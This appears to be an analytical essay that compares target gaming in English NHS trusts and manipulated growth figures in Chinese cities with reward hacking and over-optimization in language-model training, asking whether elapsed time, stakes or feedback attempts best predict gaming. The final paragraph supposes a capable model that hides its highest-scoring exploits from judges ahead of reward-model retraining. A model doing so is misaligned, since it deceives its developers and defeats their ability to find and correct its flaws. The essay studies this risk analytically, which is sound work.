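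Under the "Gresham's law" of gaming, people move from the first two types to the third. Suppose two ambulance trusts both reach 72% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The first reports 72% and gets two penalty points. The second changes the recorded times of some calls that took slightly longer than eight minutes, reports 76% and gets none. When the ratings come out, the first trust's chief executive has a worse reputation and a less secure job than the second's, although both trusts performed equally well. After a year or two, she may decide to change a few recorded times herself.

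In this account, gaming grows even if the rules and penalties stay the same. Managers already know how to change a number in a computer, but they learn that other people are doing it and that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Bevan and Hood think publishing exact targets and results made this worse.

There is little English evidence that gaming grows over time, though the idea is plausible. Bevan and Hood found gaming at between 7% and 33% of the organisations in the studies they reviewed, and inferred that the ratings pushed more organisations into it. But the 7% is for hospital waiting lists and the 33% is for ambulance response times, so the two figures don't show growth. Testing for growth would have required checking the same trusts for the same practice every year.

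### An old ambulance target with new consequences

Bevan and Hood date the jump in ambulance performance to 2002–03, when the eight-minute target became a key target. In Bevan and Hamblin's yearly counts of the trusts that met each standard, the rise starts a year earlier.

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
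| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in the country (minor target) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(There were 32 trusts in the first year and 31 afterwards. The minor target lapsed in April 2004, and the last figure in that row covers the six months after that.)

Bevan and Hamblin treat 2001–02 as the first year under the ratings, since ambulance trusts received their first stars in 2002. Managers had also just seen what happened to the dirty dozen. Another possible cause is the government's original deadline for the target, March 2001. But Wales had the same target, with a deadline at the end of 2001 and no ratings, and its ambulance service stayed at about 50% until 2004. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%.

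Wales is an imperfect comparison because its service had other problems. Auditors found old ambulances, inflexible shifts and failed purchases of equipment, even though Wales spent more per person than rural services in England. The comparison within England avoids this difficulty because the same crews and control rooms answered all the calls in the table, and had done so for equally long. Results improved dramatically only for the calls where poor performance could get a chief executive dismissed.

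Despite the 1996 date, many trusts had worked under the new target for only two or three years when the ratings arrived. They first had to introduce a system for sorting calls by urgency, and the earliest began reporting against the target in 1998–99.

After the first year of ratings, the number of trusts that met the key target doubled from 13 to 26, while the penalties for missing it stayed broadly the same. This gradual rise suggests that trusts were learning, and much of what they learned was how to run a faster service. London performed worst in 2000–01, at 42%, but later reached 75% after better planning and budgeting. In Essex, new managers bought vehicles and improved staffing.

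Altered response times explain only a small part of the improvement. Inspectors noticed that some trusts recorded suspiciously many responses at just under eight minutes. They estimated that the most dramatic alterations raised a trust's result by at most 6%, compared with improvements of up to 20% since 1999. A larger problem may have been that the government let each trust define a life-threatening call. Some trusts put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category and others more than 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues moved a call to a less urgent category when an ambulance was going to be late, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

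The target also encouraged trusts to keep ambulances in towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes, so people in rural areas may have waited longer. True performance also seems to have fallen for patients whose condition was serious but not immediately life-threatening. The number of trusts that met the minor target for these patients fell from 18 to 7 in three years, and part of that fall came before the target lapsed.

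The eight-minute target was meant to save lives, mainly after cardiac arrests. In a Scottish study of patients whom ambulances had reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that survival would rise to between 8% and 10% if ambulances arrived within eight or five minutes. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also measuring how often crews restart a patient's circulation. If response times improved but this figure didn't, someone should investigate how the trust achieved the faster times.

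### Waiting lists in four countries

By March 2003 hardly anyone in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those three countries neither published star ratings nor dismissed managers for missing targets. In Wales, hospitals that missed their targets were widely thought to get extra money.

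The comparison with Wales is especially useful because England and Wales had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001 (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, *Naming & Shaming*, 2009). Afterwards the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed.

The Scottish figure is less certain. Scotland's published statistics left out patients with a special status, which some received because, for example, they had turned down an admission date or their treatment had low priority. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the statistics included only about 79,000 of them. Among those included, almost nobody had waited over 12 months, much like in England.

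Propper and colleagues dealt with this by using three datasets, one of which included the uncounted patients whose waits were known. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. For example, if long waits fell from 30% to 22% in England and rose from 20% to 21% in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of 9 percentage points. They found in all three datasets that the English policy reduced long waits. The share of patients waiting more than six months fell by between 6 and 9 points relative to Scotland. The longest waits fell the most in proportion, with those over 12 months falling by around 60%.

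England's health budget also grew quickly in these years. When Propper and colleagues allowed for spending or staff numbers, most of their estimates shrank, but the effect remained. They couldn't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions or the publication of each hospital's results, because England introduced all of them together.

The effect appeared almost immediately and grew nearly every year. Hospitals may have become better at shortening waits, or at hiding them. But the target also became harder to meet, because the maximum wait allowed fell by three months every year, so the effect would probably have grown even if managers had learned nothing.

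Wales and Northern Ireland also reported dramatic improvements after 2003. Bevan and Hood suggest that England's results embarrassed them into action, but wonder whether they were gaming their figures too. Scotland eventually matched England by holding hospitals more strictly to account for their targets, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research. Scottish hospitals had more years of experience by then, but they had worked under waiting-time guarantees since the 1990s without a similar improvement.

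### Four hours on paper and in patients' memories

Unlike most of the other targets, the four-hour emergency target has an audit measure. Besides collecting hospitals' own figures, the health inspectorate asked patients how long they had spent in the department. Their answers did not affect whether a hospital met the target.

| | 2002/03 | 2004/05 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who said they spent less than four hours | 69% | 77% |
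| Official figures | 139 of 158 trusts saw at least 90% of patients in time | 96% of patients |

Performance improved by 8 percentage points in two years, according to patients. Some of them probably misjudged the time or started counting before the hospital did. But if they made similar mistakes in both years, the improvement is still real. The National Audit Office also found that patients had become more satisfied as waits got shorter.

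In 2004/05 the official figure exceeded the patients' figure by 19 points. The gap in 2002/03 is harder to calculate because the official figure for that year counts successful trusts rather than averaging across patients. If the 139 successful trusts averaged 92% and the other 19 averaged 80% (invented figures), the national average would have been about 91% and the gap 22 points, slightly larger than in 2004/05.

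The audit office, however, reported that 77% of patients spent no more than four hours in the department in 2002, only 8 points above the survey figure. The two official figures may differ because performance was improving quickly, or because hospitals made a special effort in the period that counted for the ratings. Depending on which is right, the gap between the official and survey figures either more than doubled or hardly changed. The records therefore provide good evidence that true performance rose, but no clear evidence that the gap widened.

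Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target shortened the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Mortality fell by 14%, although hurried decisions near the deadline could have harmed patients and the extra admissions could be seen as a way to meet it. Mortality is a much better measure of performance than waiting time, because the purpose of an emergency department is to keep people alive and well.

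### Did hospitals neglect other patients?

A hospital can shorten waits for planned operations by doing more of them, by taking staff and beds from other patients, or by taking people off the list. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) tested for all three, again by comparing England with Scotland.

They estimate that the policy shortened the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals carried out more planned treatment, with no apparent reduction in emergency care. They found no sign that hospitals had moved patients up or down the list just to avoid missing a target. The quality of care did not fall, and on some measures it rose.

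However, Propper and colleagues found some manipulation of the waiting lists. Only patients on the "active" list counted towards the target. Hospitals could suspend patients who were too ill for surgery or couldn't attend, and the time spent suspended did not count. They could also remove patients who had died or no longer needed treatment. Both options had legitimate uses, but managers could also use them to avoid missing the target when a patient was about to exceed the limit. English hospitals suspended and removed patients in ways that looked like a response to the target. The researchers conclude from their quality measures that this did not harm patients' health.

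*You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, reports that shorter average waits were associated with higher readmission rates across 161 English trusts. Hospitals that were nearly full may have made room for new patients by sending some others home too early. Propper and colleagues found no apparent reduction in length of stay, which counts against that explanation, but a national average could hide early discharges at particular hospitals.

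A hospital's star rating was a poor guide to its clinical care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A hospital could have three stars despite a dangerously bad department, or none despite an excellent one. The targets probably helped the average patient, but they could seriously harm patients whose needs were not measured, such as the eye patients in Bristol.

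### After the star ratings

Ambulance records from 2006 suggest that gaming did not fade after July 2005, as it should have if fear of a zero rating had been its only cause. That year, whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS fraud service, and the Department of Health then reported that six of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some trusts started the clock late, and others changed a call's category after the ambulance had arrived, which inspectors had been able to prove only once before.

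At the Wiltshire ambulance trust, control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had already identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the trust had changed its leadership at least twice since then. Staff who knew how to alter the times evidently kept doing so under new managers, which suggests that an organisation can retain what it has learned about gaming.

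But the targets remained in force after the star ratings ended, and the auditors who investigated Wiltshire described a culture in which managers' jobs depended on meeting them. The case therefore shows that gaming continued without public ratings, but it can't show what would have happened if managers had faced no penalty for missing targets.

Gaming also became harder to detect. Site visits had uncovered much of the earlier gaming, but responsibility for checking the quality of NHS data passed to the Healthcare Commission, which had no staff based in hospitals and relied more on statistics and self-assessment. Fewer known cases after 2005 would therefore be weak evidence that trusts had become more honest. Bevan and Hood recommended an independent body to audit performance data, and less predictable assessments. They compare such assessments to speed cameras, because drivers may know where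 the cameras are but not which ones are switched on or what speed sets them off.

The research review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* reports that the government lowered the four-hour emergency target from 98% to 95% in June 2010 and made it one of several quality indicators in April 2011. According to LSE, ministers first seemed to abandon waiting-time targets and then reaffirmed them. In 2017, supporters of the four-hour target quoted by Medical Xpress acknowledged that the NHS as a whole had not met it since 2015, and blamed rising demand and full hospitals.

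Hospitals that openly report missing a target are not hiding all of the shortfall. They may have gamed less once failure was common and chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over it. Or they may have gamed as much as before while demand grew by more than gaming could conceal, in which case the official figure would fall but the gap between reported and actual performance would stay the same. Only an audit measure that covers both periods, such as the patient survey, could distinguish these explanations.

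By 2022 NHS England was planning to abolish the four-hour target. Black (2022) argued against this in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*. Complete official data for two years linked waits much longer than four hours to notably higher mortality among admitted patients, although critics had called the limit arbitrary and unconnected to patients' health.

NHS England still set waiting-time targets for March 2026, but well below the formal standards. It asked hospitals to see 78% of emergency patients within four hours (the standard is 95%) and to treat 65% of planned patients within 18 weeks of referral (the standard is 92%). In September 2025 the government also began publishing league tables of trusts and promised the best performers more freedom over their money, much as it had in 2001.

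These tables put reputations at stake again, and many senior staff remember the star ratings. Removals from waiting lists deserve particular attention because a list shrinks by one whether a hospital treats a patient or just removes them. Many removals are justified, since patients recover, die or go elsewhere. To check for unjustified ones, an auditor would have to contact a random sample of the people removed and ask whether they still needed treatment.

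## Do years or stakes match training steps better?

English managers worked under much the same targets for years, and they also faced harsher consequences than before. Each fact suggests a different comparison with a training run. If years correspond to training steps, a year under an unchanged measure equals some fixed number of steps, and gaming should grow as time passes. If stakes are a better match for optimization pressure, a bonus or threat corresponds to the size of the reward divided by the KL penalty coefficient, and gaming should grow when the bonus or threat increases.

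The division matters because institutions also have something like a penalty. Scruples, effort and the risk of exposure all discourage people from departing from ordinary practice. The Soviet decree of 1961, which allowed prison sentences for false accounting, therefore lowered the stakes in this sense, even if directors' bonuses stayed the same.

### The case for each

Years match training steps better than stakes do when the stakes don't change. English exam results took about three years to recover after the exams changed, and in a training run without a KL penalty the result depends almost entirely on the number of steps. The main objection is that every training step includes an attempt to raise the score, while a year may include none if nobody cares about the measure.

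Stakes explain more when people already know the trick. A control-room worker needs a reason to change a recorded time, but no practice. But stakes can't produce a loophole that nobody has found. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula as Korbak and colleagues, in which the reward only scales a response's starting probability up or down. A response whose starting probability is zero therefore stays at zero, however large the reward.

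Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a very rare response may be out of reach in practice. Aouad and colleagues applied the formula to a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. A trick with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only an 8% chance of appearing in such a pool, and if it doesn't appear, no increase in the stakes can produce it. If every possible response were available, high enough stakes would make the trick common. For example, if the trick earned 1 and everything else earned 0, scaling up the rewards until the trick's reward was 11.5 times the penalty coefficient would make it as common as all other responses combined.

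Theoretical work on simplified training suggests that steps and stakes act together. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a model that chooses among a fixed set of strategies and earns a reward for answers that pass an automatic check. In its idealized version of training, the effect of time depends only on time divided by the strength of the penalty, so training twice as long has the same effect as halving the penalty. The penalty changes only how fast the model moves in this version, and the model never reaches an end point.

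*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) describes training that does have an end point. At each step, the model covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. The method pays a bonus for random choices instead of charging for distance from a starting model, but the two are equivalent if the starting model makes all responses equally likely. In that case, the logarithm of the odds of a trick against an honest response after t steps is

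(g/c)[1 − (1 − cη)ᵗ]

Here g is the extra reward for the trick, c is the penalty coefficient and η is the learning rate. The first factor, g/c, represents the stakes, and the bracket is the share of the distance that the model has covered. Early in training, the whole expression is close to gηt, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the number of steps, and the penalty hardly matters. Later the bracket approaches 1, and only g/c matters. (This assumes that larger rewards cause larger updates, an effect that the Adam optimizer mostly removes.)

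### A toy model

In a simple model of an institution, gaming is a similar product, the stakes times the share of loopholes that agents know. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it sets that share to 1 − exp(−0.3t) after t years.

| Years under the measure | Share of loopholes known | Gaming at stakes 1 | Gaming at stakes 5 | Gaming at stakes 5 if stakes speed up learning |
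|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.26 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3.88 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

In the basic version, stakes determine the ceiling on gaming, and years determine how close gaming is to that ceiling. There is more gaming after one year at stakes 5 than there ever is at stakes 1.

The basic version is unrealistic because agents learn equally fast even when nothing depends on the measure. The last column multiplies the learning rate by the stakes, so the share becomes 1 − exp(−0.3 × stakes × t). Agents then learn as much in one year at stakes 5 as in five years at stakes 1. At stakes 5, gaming at the end of the first year is three times as high as in the basic version, but the ceiling is the same.

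The two versions predict different amounts of gaming when a measure first gains stakes. Suppose a measure has no consequences for five years and then has stakes of 1. In the basic version, agents already know 78% of the loopholes, so gaming jumps to 0.78. If learning depends on stakes, agents know none of the loopholes at first, and gaming reaches only 0.26 a year later. A sudden jump therefore suggests that people already knew the tricks or didn't need to search for them.

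Machine learning offers some support for the second version. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* predicts slow progress when a model's likely responses all earn about the same reward, so the same reward model can teach one starting model quickly and another slowly. Progress depends on how much the agent can gain by changing what it currently does, which may be very little even if the total reward is large.

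One result fits neither version. In an experiment by Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, higher pay made students more strategic at first but made no difference by the end, as if stakes affected only the speed of learning. In the toy model, a difference in stakes always leaves a permanent difference in gaming. That makes sense if a larger reward can outweigh deterrents such as guilt or the risk of dismissal, but the students faced no such deterrents.

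### Four tests

The two comparisons make different predictions in four situations.

| Situation | If gaming follows years | If gaming follows stakes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes at fixed stakes | It grows | It stays level | English results rose for about three years under new exams. Chicago's scores stayed nearly flat while little depended on the test. |
| Stakes change on a fixed date | It doesn't jump | It jumps | English ambulance results rose from the first year of star ratings, while Welsh results stayed at about 50%. |
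| An authority replaces the measure at the same stakes | It falls, then grows again | It stays level | Mathematics scores in an American district fell by over half a school year on a new test, then recovered. |
| Experienced agents enter | They game from the start | They act like newcomers | Experienced Chilean salespeople took the ratchet into account and new ones didn't. Chinese managers playing an unfamiliar game at first acted like students. |

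Most of this evidence concerns scores or strategic behaviour in general, not gaming alone. Much of the ambulance improvement was real, and some of the fall on a new school test came from unfamiliar questions. Still, years can't explain why results diverged between England and Wales, nor can stakes explain why scores fell when only the test changed. The toy model can explain both if learning depends on stakes and if a new measure makes old knowledge useless.

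Lowering the stakes is a clearer test than raising them, because people don't forget how to game a measure when the reward disappears. *Mayors’ Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023) uses data on Chinese mayors from 2003 to 2013, when local economic growth counted heavily towards promotion. Age limits gave mayors a last chance of promotion at 57 and very little chance at 58. The chance of promotion raised reported growth by 3.4 percentage points, but had almost no effect on electricity use, the number of new firms, or growth in night-time light, which satellites record and mayors can't alter.

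The results held when Zeng and Zhou compared the same mayor at both ages. A mayor presumably knows as much about adjusting statistics at 58 as at 57, so learning can't explain the difference. The researchers also tested whether night-time light is too crude to register real growth. They checked how it responded to two economic shocks and concluded that it would reflect a change of 1.5 points. After 2013, when growth counted for less in promotions, the effect on reported growth also disappeared.

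### City leaders in their first term

Gaming can also grow year after year because the incentives change during an official's term. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, compared official growth figures for Chinese cities with the growth predicted from night-time light. The cities' top officials increasingly exaggerated growth over their first term, most of all in its last year. On a graph, this would look much like a learning curve.

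The study's other findings suggest that competition for promotion caused the rise. Leaders exaggerated more when their rivals reported better performance, especially rivals from economically similar cities, and exaggeration improved their chances of promotion. But they also had reasons to hold back, because a good result could raise the next target and they could blame poor figures on their predecessors. Both restraints should weaken towards the end of a term, since a leader who expects to leave won't have to meet the next target and, after several years in office, can't blame a predecessor as easily.

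Leaders have another reason to wait before exaggerating growth, because the errors compound. Suppose a city's economy grows by 5% a year, but its leader reports 7% every year. After five years, reported GDP is about 10% too high. If a successor reported the true GDP the next year, the economy would appear to shrink by 4.5% when it had grown by 5%. A leader who exaggerated only in the last year would leave a much smaller error. Zeng and Zhou found that new mayors tended to report lower growth in their first year if their predecessors had had strong promotion incentives, possibly because they were correcting inherited figures.

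*Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* (Xu, Xu and Si, 2022), an earlier version of the study, adds that rivals reinforced one another's exaggeration and that good local institutions restrained it. Exaggeration could therefore escalate across a group of cities even if no leader became better at it.

Shen (2024), in *Cheat and Get Promoted*, compared official growth with growth estimated from night-time light in 330 Chinese cities between 1998 and 2020. The gap widened in years when the Communist Party held its national congress, which happens every five years. Every city reaches a congress year at the same time, however long its leader has served, so individual learning is an unlikely cause. If many terms end around a congress, the two studies may partly describe the same effect. But Zeng and Zhou point out that mayors stay for only about three years on average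 and often change jobs between congresses.

Leaders may still have become more skilled during their first term. Following them into a second term or another city would help settle this, because any skill they gained should remain after the pressure of the final year ends.

True performance can also decline over the years because an authority asks for less. Li and colleagues analyse a firm that can't replace its measure because total output is the only useful one. To keep a worker honest, the firm may have to tell him which of his two tasks matters more and stop requiring the other. In some conditions, it does best to announce this at a random time. Firms that started out identical then decline at different times, and an outsider could easily conclude that their workers had learned to game the measure.

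### Attempts with feedback

A third candidate is the number of times an agent tries something and sees what it earns. This matches how a training run finds a loophole more closely than years or stakes do. Suppose each attempt has a 2.5% chance of revealing a given loophole. An agent who gets a result every month has a 26% chance of finding it within a year and a 78% chance within five years, the same figures as in the toy model. An agent who gets one result a year has only a 12% chance of finding it within five years.

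The number of attempts in a year or a training step varies widely. A Soviet director filing monthly reports could make 240 attempts in 20 years, fewer than a single training step with 256 answers contains.

Counting attempts also deals with the main objection to counting years, because a year without attempts adds nothing to the total. Stakes matter indirectly, by making people try more often. The number of attempts also depends on the measure. England's January exams, for example, gave schools more results to learn from each year.

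An agent learns little from an attempt unless it can see the result. Li and colleagues describe a review process that the FBI introduced in the late 2000s, in which field offices answered questions from headquarters. Staff learned to give answers that headquarters would accept, regardless of the facts, and at each meeting they could see which answers worked. Li and colleagues also model a worker who learns by shirking. Only the attempts that the firm fails to notice are useful to the worker, because being caught ends the job.

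The number of attempts is a poor guide to gaming when people can learn how to game a target without trying anything. Job-training staff could study the rules for graduation dates, and the envelope-stuffers in Texas held back because the experimenters had told them when their pay would fall. Once people know a loophole, stakes are again the better guide to how much they use it, as with the Chinese mayors who lost their chance of promotion.

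Institutions rarely record the number of attempts, but they usually record how often a measure is reported. Researchers could compare two measures with similar stakes, one reported monthly and the other yearly. Gaming should grow faster under the monthly measure if attempts matter most, and at the same speed under both if years matter most.

### Does retraining create a ratchet?

Holding back makes sense only if a good result now makes later rewards harder to earn and the agent cares about those later rewards. Neither condition holds in ordinary training against a fixed reward model. An answer that scores 0.8 at step 100 would still score 0.8 at step 500, and the algorithm reinforces it regardless of what rewards the model could get at later steps. In Weitzman's formula for the Soviet manager, λ would be zero and the agent would keep the whole bonus.

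GRPO doesn't reward a model for holding back either, even though its standard rises with performance. It compares each answer with the average for its group, so an answer with a reward of 0.6 may beat an average of 0.5 early in training but fall short of an average of 0.7 later. However, the algorithm gives an answer no credit for keeping later averages low.

Developers can also retrain the reward model between rounds, and the benefit that Gao and colleagues estimated follows from their formula for the gold reward. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Together, the rounds gain

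d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is β·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, one round gains 0.98, two gain 2.71 and four gain 4.44. A single round goes well past its peak at 2.72, whereas each of the four rounds covers only 1.25 and stays on the rising part of the curve.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. It implies that the highest possible gain is proportional to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. They also note that retraining doesn't help with the part of the problem that α captures, such as ordinary noise in the reward model.

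Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round, and the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances, provided the language model had restarted from its original version each time. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

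The results were much worse when the language model continued from where the previous round had ended. It over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which left later training little to learn from. An institution that changes its measure usually also continues from where it was, because its staff keep their habits and knowledge. The developers' best option is to go back to a model that has never been trained against any reward model, which has no practical equivalent in a hospital or school.

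Retraining the reward model is therefore more like replacing a measure, as in the job-training programme, than like a ratchet. It changes which answers score well but doesn't require a higher score for the same reward. It does meet one condition for strategic restraint, because the model's current answers influence the next reward model. If the model exploits a flaw now, judges may notice, and the next reward model may penalize answers that exploit it.

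The other condition is still missing, because the algorithm doesn't reward a model in one round for what it will earn in the next. A model that could anticipate retraining and cared about later rounds might hold back its highest-scoring tricks for a while so that the judges wouldn't see them, whereas Soviet managers held back output. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.
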